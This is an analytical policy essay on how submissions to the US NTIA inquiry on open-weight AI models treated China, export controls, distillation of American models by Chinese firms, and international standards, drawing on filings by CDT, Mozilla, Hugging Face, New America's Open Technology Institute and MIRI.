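Chinese military researchers fine-tuned an American model to build ChatBIT, much as Withers had expected, even though Meta's license prohibited military use. But the case provides little evidence of how much they gained. The think tank wrote that the Chinese military had "deployed" a Llama-based model, but the Reuters passage it quotes describes a research paper, which is not evidence that any unit used the tool.

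It is also unclear whether the researchers in question used a model that Meta had deliberately released openly. Llama 2 and the first Llama both came in a 13-billion-parameter size. Meta had meant the first Llama only for approved researchers, but it leaked online in March 2023. If that was the version used, a policy covering only open releases might not have kept it from them.

The think tank expected chip controls to widen the American lead and noted that Congress was considering the ENFORCE Act, a bill to authorize export controls on some AI models. Meta was lobbying against the bill.

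### The 2025 export rule

In January 2025, during the Biden administration's last week in office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule mostly dealt with chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about 120 times as many as the largest Llama 2 by the rule of thumb above. It exempted any model whose weights the developer had published.

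Under the 2025 rule, an American company would have needed a license to send the weights of such a model privately to a lab in Beijing, but could have posted them online without one, and the same lab could then have downloaded them. The rule made sense as protection against theft and quiet transfers, but it did not address the spread of capability through open releases, which was the subject of the NTIA inquiry. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had told NTIA that it was not yet asking for export controls on models, but that the government should prepare them in case open models became biologically dangerous, a case the 2025 rule also did not cover.

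The controls had little chance to work because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

### Distillation through closed models

The submissions that recommended APIs treated them mainly as a way to detect and stop misuse. They focused less on the possibility that a rival could learn from the answers through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It does not need the strong model's weights or any information about how that model was built.

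On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice during talks in July.

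Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is conclusive, because the US government has a reason to stress copying and people close to the Chinese companies have a reason to play it down.

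Even the more modest version weakens the case for relying on APIs. OpenAI can cut off a hacker's account, as it said, and it can cut off a company that it catches distilling, but by then the company has the model's answers and can keep training on them. APIs still give the developer more control than an open release, because distillation takes time, costs money and usually captures only part of what the original model can do.

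*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, says some administration officials had suggested they were about to put export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying. It argues against a ban but says open models should face the same duties to reduce risk as closed ones.

Such retaliation might punish the companies, but it would not reverse the spread of the capability. Once a Chinese developer distills a closed American model and publishes the new model, anyone can download it, including the hackers whose accounts OpenAI closed in 2024.

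## Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, CDT and academics on foreign risk and shared rules

The nonprofits, academics and open-source companies that defended open models had no common position on China, and generally wrote less about it than Meta or Withers did. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group in Washington, argued that China would have good open models whatever the United States did. Hugging Face (2024), which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, thought hostile states would rather build their own models. Some others did not mention foreign countries at all.

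### What Mozilla, CDT and 45 others agreed on

Two days before comments were due, Mozilla (the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser) and CDT sent a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Twenty-three organizations and 24 academics signed the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). They agreed that open models bring large benefits, that policy should rest on evidence of marginal risk, and that any remedy should target a well-defined risk.

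The letter does not discuss China, foreign competition or international rules. It comes closest when it warns that broad export controls on weights could do serious harm and "may be impractical". It supports the second point with a paper from February 2020, a few months before OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Far more organizations could afford to train a leading model then, so the paper is weak support for a claim about the most expensive models of 2024.

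EleutherAI, New America's Open Technology Institute and several researchers from Stanford and Princeton also signed. Their signatures show that they accepted the letter's three points but don't show what any of them thought about China.

Mozilla also filed its own comments. Its August 2024 post, *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, quotes the filing's warning that "rash decisions" could do "irreparable damage" to open-source AI, and says Mozilla had asked governments to fund research. The post does not mention China or international rules, but it quotes so little of the filing that this is weak evidence the filing omitted them too.

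EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes open models. Searches did not find its filing. According to a summary by the Open Source Initiative, EleutherAI called restrictions on open weights a costly measure with "comparatively little benefit". It is unclear from the summary whether foreign models were part of the reason.

### CDT's list of foreign open models

CDT accepted that open releases help anyone, in China or elsewhere, who wants to build AI without depending on a few closed developers. But it doubted that an American restriction would change much, because China could get open models from many other places (pages 24-25).

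CDT's evidence came from two lists. The first was Hugging Face's public leaderboard, which CDT sorted by size to show the models with more than 35 billion parameters, of which Llama 2 was the only American one. The second was a list of models that China could get regardless of US policy. The table combines the two lists but omits Llama 2.

| Model | Origin | Largest version, in billions of parameters | Starting weights |
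|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | China | 72 | Own |
| DeepSeek | China | 67 | Own |
| Yi | China | 34 | Own |
| Baichuan 2 | China | 13 | Own |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 180 | Own |
| BLOOM | International project | 176 | Own |
| Mixtral 8x7B | France | 47 | Own |
| Stable Beluga | Britain | 70 | Meta's Llama models |

This was much better evidence than Meta's list of rivals, where the Chinese models were apparently all closed. By March 2024, Alibaba and DeepSeek had each published weights for a model about as large as the biggest Llama 2, so Chinese companies were already able and willing to release such models.

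The lists have some weaknesses. Size is a poor guide to quality, and CDT did not give the models' scores. Yi falls just below CDT's stated cutoff. More seriously, Stable Beluga would not have existed without an American release, because Stability AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama models.

CDT also thought a restriction would slow the development of open models worldwide and could give foreign developers a better chance to dominate the field in the meantime. It considered both effects harmful. An official worried about Chinese military use might see the slowdown as a benefit, and would then have to weigh it against the lost market share.

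CDT said it had not seen a major Chinese open model built on Llama 2's weights. It mentioned a report that one startup had used a variant of Llama's architecture, and cited a reply EleutherAI had posted the day before comments were due, which said the similarity was unremarkable because all modern language models have similar architectures. This answers part of Withers's case well, since a shared design does not show that a Chinese lab depended on Meta. It does not address labs that run or fine-tune American weights privately, which outsiders would rarely see.

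CDT acknowledged that its understanding was incomplete because it had no access to classified information. It still wanted agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to help decide the policy alongside those that oversee national security (page 40).

### Marginal risk when the user is a state

Researchers at Stanford and Princeton urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk compared with closed models and existing tools such as search engines (Stanford HAI, 2024). CDT added a comparison with smaller specialized models that would be even harder to control (page 14).

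These comparisons leave out who is using the model, which matters a lot when the user is a state. A laboratory with enough chips to train an equal model saves only some time and money by downloading one, but a laboratory short of chips gains a model it could not have made, unless somebody else has already published one as good. For example, a Chinese military institute that could not train a large model in March 2024 could have downloaded Llama 2, but it could also have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen, so Llama probably added little. An American model well ahead of Qwen would have added much more.

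An open release also adds more for a Chinese user than for an ordinary customer in the United States, because a closed model is a poor substitute for weights the user can keep. OpenAI did not officially offer its services in mainland China. State-linked hackers gained access anyway before OpenAI banned them, but a military would be unwise to build an important system on an account that an American company could close.

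Hugging Face addressed states in only one sentence (page 7), which said that open-weight models were "unnecessary for state actor threats" and that states wanting to use large models would probably prefer to build their own. This is plausible for a well-equipped national laboratory, but a state's many users also include military units and small contractors, and most of them cannot train a large model. Hugging Face cited the same EleutherAI post about a startup's architecture, which is weak evidence of what governments prefer.

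On the same page, Hugging Face listed conditions under which models make threats worse, including that the malicious actor could not build a tailored model itself. A laboratory cut off from advanced chips could easily meet that condition, but Hugging Face did not discuss export controls on chips or apply the condition to states.

It argued that high costs would not limit strong models to a few developers, because the American company Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive one for $10 million (page 3). Many Chinese companies could afford that, but Databricks used about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules barred from sale to China.

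CDT did not consider a laboratory short of chips either, and its evidence on weapons mostly concerned people outside government. It cited a RAND exercise in which teams played nonstate attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet (page 19). RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 and found improvements too small to be significant. CDT added that attackers lack materials and equipment more than information. This evidence has little bearing on a government that already has biologists and laboratories, and most of the concern about China was about military and economic competition.

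The marginal-risk method can handle such cases. CDT summarized a fuller version from a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which covers six things: the threat, the existing risk, existing defenses, evidence of added risk, possible new defenses, and the assumptions behind the analysis. In China's case, chip controls are one of the main existing defenses. An open release partly undoes them, and an analysis that compares a model only with a search engine would not account for this.

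### The Open Technology Institute on foreign policy

New America is a Washington think tank whose Open Technology Institute works on access to digital technology. *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) lists foreign policy among five national objectives for judging open models, alongside cybersecurity, public accountability, the economy and community control. Its section "Geopolitics & Geoeconomics" covers the benefits on page 12 and the risks on page 13.

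Trivedi and Meysenburg concluded that open models play "an essential role" in advancing all five objectives (page 4) and that their benefits outweigh their risks (page 9). Like Meta, they expected openness to strengthen American competitiveness, but they worried more about a few large companies controlling AI. That concern leads to a somewhat different policy. A single popular American open model might be enough to keep foreign rivals from setting the standard, but the institute wanted large and small open systems to do well alongside closed ones.

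They recommended that the government consider the full range of its security and foreign policy goals before taking sweeping action against one risk, whether that risk was vague or very narrow (page 18). An official concerned about a foreign military using Llama would therefore also have to consider how a restriction would affect American influence elsewhere. The recommendation is sensible, but it includes no method for weighing one goal against the other. NTIA considered both effects and could not say which was larger.

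The filing also asked policymakers to identify "measurable and foreseeable harms" (page 9), a standard that is difficult to apply to strategic risks. The government could foresee that American weights would help some Chinese laboratories, but nobody had measured how much. If officials must wait for a measurement, the weights will already be public when they get it. The supposed benefits of openness for American influence are just as hard to measure, so a fair test would hold both to the same standard.

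Trivedi and Meysenburg, drawing on a 1999 article by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, thought the relationship between open software and open societies was worth examining, but they declined to treat the two as equivalent (pages 6-7). CDT's list supports their caution, since several of the leading open models came from China and the United Arab Emirates.

They wrote that their comments mostly answered questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 (page 3). NTIA asked about working with other countries in question 7, so international rules were not a main subject of the comments.

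### Would others publish anyway?

CDT opposes restricting exports of open models partly because it expects others abroad to keep publishing them if American companies stop. Meta assumes the same when it warns about a vacuum, as does the Center for Data Innovation (2024) when it calls restrictions ineffective.

This is right only if somebody outside the United States can train an equal model without American weights, wants to publish it, and does so fairly soon. CDT had good evidence for all three conditions at the level of Llama 2, but the evidence was thin for the most capable models. Hugging Face wrote that a comparable open model had followed every prominent recent closed one (page 2), but no open model clearly matched GPT-4, which was a year old by then. Hugging Face's example was GPT-3, which Meta's OPT and the international project BLOOM had followed in 2022. An American restriction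 could have stopped OPT, leaving only BLOOM.

Even where the claim is true, it shows only that one country acting alone will achieve little. That country could drop the idea of a restriction or try to persuade the other likely publishers to adopt it too. The choice depends on how serious the harm is and whether those publishers, some of them Chinese, would agree.

CDT focused mainly on harm. It thought nobody had yet shown that open models posed enough marginal risk to justify broad limits, and it considered the risk of AI escaping human control especially speculative (pages 22-24). On that view, a worldwide limit would be as unjustified as an American one, and foreign releases are only an additional reason not to restrict open models.

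The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI, 2024) told NTIA that its answers would mainly concern powerful autonomous AI and the risk of losing human control over it. If a published model could cause that kind of disaster, it would endanger everyone whichever country it came from, so the likelihood of foreign releases would be a strong reason to seek an international agreement. CDT had a very different view of the danger, so it and MIRI could agree about Chinese capability and still reach opposite conclusions.

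An international agreement would not remove CDT's legal objection, because a treaty cannot override the First Amendment. CDT argued that courts might treat model weights as protected expression, although it acknowledged that people cannot read weights the way they read computer code (page 34). A requirement to get a license before publishing would be the hardest rule to defend (page 35).

However, coordination could help the government meet one part of the legal test. CDT quoted *Junger v. Daley*, a ruling on encryption software, which requires the government to show that a restriction will reduce the harm "in a direct and material way". CDT did not connect this requirement to coordination, but it is hard to meet when people can download an equal foreign model, and easier if other countries have the same limit.

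### Shared standards, and whether China had a place in them

CDT quoted the executive order's request for ideas about "international mechanisms" (page 29), but said it would focus on best practices and the First Amendment, and it proposed no arrangement with other countries. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the United States to defend open models abroad, which would mean coordinating against restrictions. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024), a filing by academics and other experts, opens by restating the inquiry's general purpose. The group's views on China or coordination are not clear from that opening.

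Hugging Face (page 17) wanted the United States to work especially with allies such as the UK, Singapore and France, and thought governments should share reports of vulnerabilities and security incidents mainly among allies. It also wanted international standards that included "countries with differing values and regulatory approaches". It said the most urgent standard would cover what developers should disclose about their models, and each country could adjust it to its own laws. It suggested common methods for testing models in different languages and cultures.

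Hugging Face did not name China, but China could fit into the wider group. This division makes sense because the United States would be reluctant to tell a rival about an unfixed flaw but would lose little if Chinese companies described their training data in the same format as American ones. Disclosure would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, though, and Hugging Face did not propose a shared limit on releases. When NTIA asked about differences between jurisdictions, Hugging Face answered that legal uncertainty could hamper research across borders (page 8).

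Hugging Face also recommended learning from the European Union's AI Office, which it praised for keeping definitions up to date and judging case by case which models pose a systemic risk (page 18). The office was about a month old, so it had little experience to share. Hugging Face wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to play a similar role, which would not have committed the United States to European rules.

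Shared standards also need shared definitions, and defining openness was already difficult. Trivedi and Meysenburg set out an illustrative scale from open to closed, and listed xAI's Grok among the models without published weights (page 6), although xAI had released its weights ten days earlier. They noted that such models are hard to place, and preferred common rules for all foundation models. Open models complicate common rules too because, as Mozilla (2024) pointed out to NIST that September, their developers do not run them as a service. A standard that requires developers to monitor users would therefore be of little use once people in another country had downloaded the weights.

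Hugging Face already required documentation for anything on its site with more than 10,000 downloads (page 17). The rule applied across borders, covering Alibaba's Qwen as well as Meta's Llama, and no government had to agree to it. But Hugging Face can enforce it only on its own site, and Chinese developers can publish instead on ModelScope, a rival site run by Alibaba.
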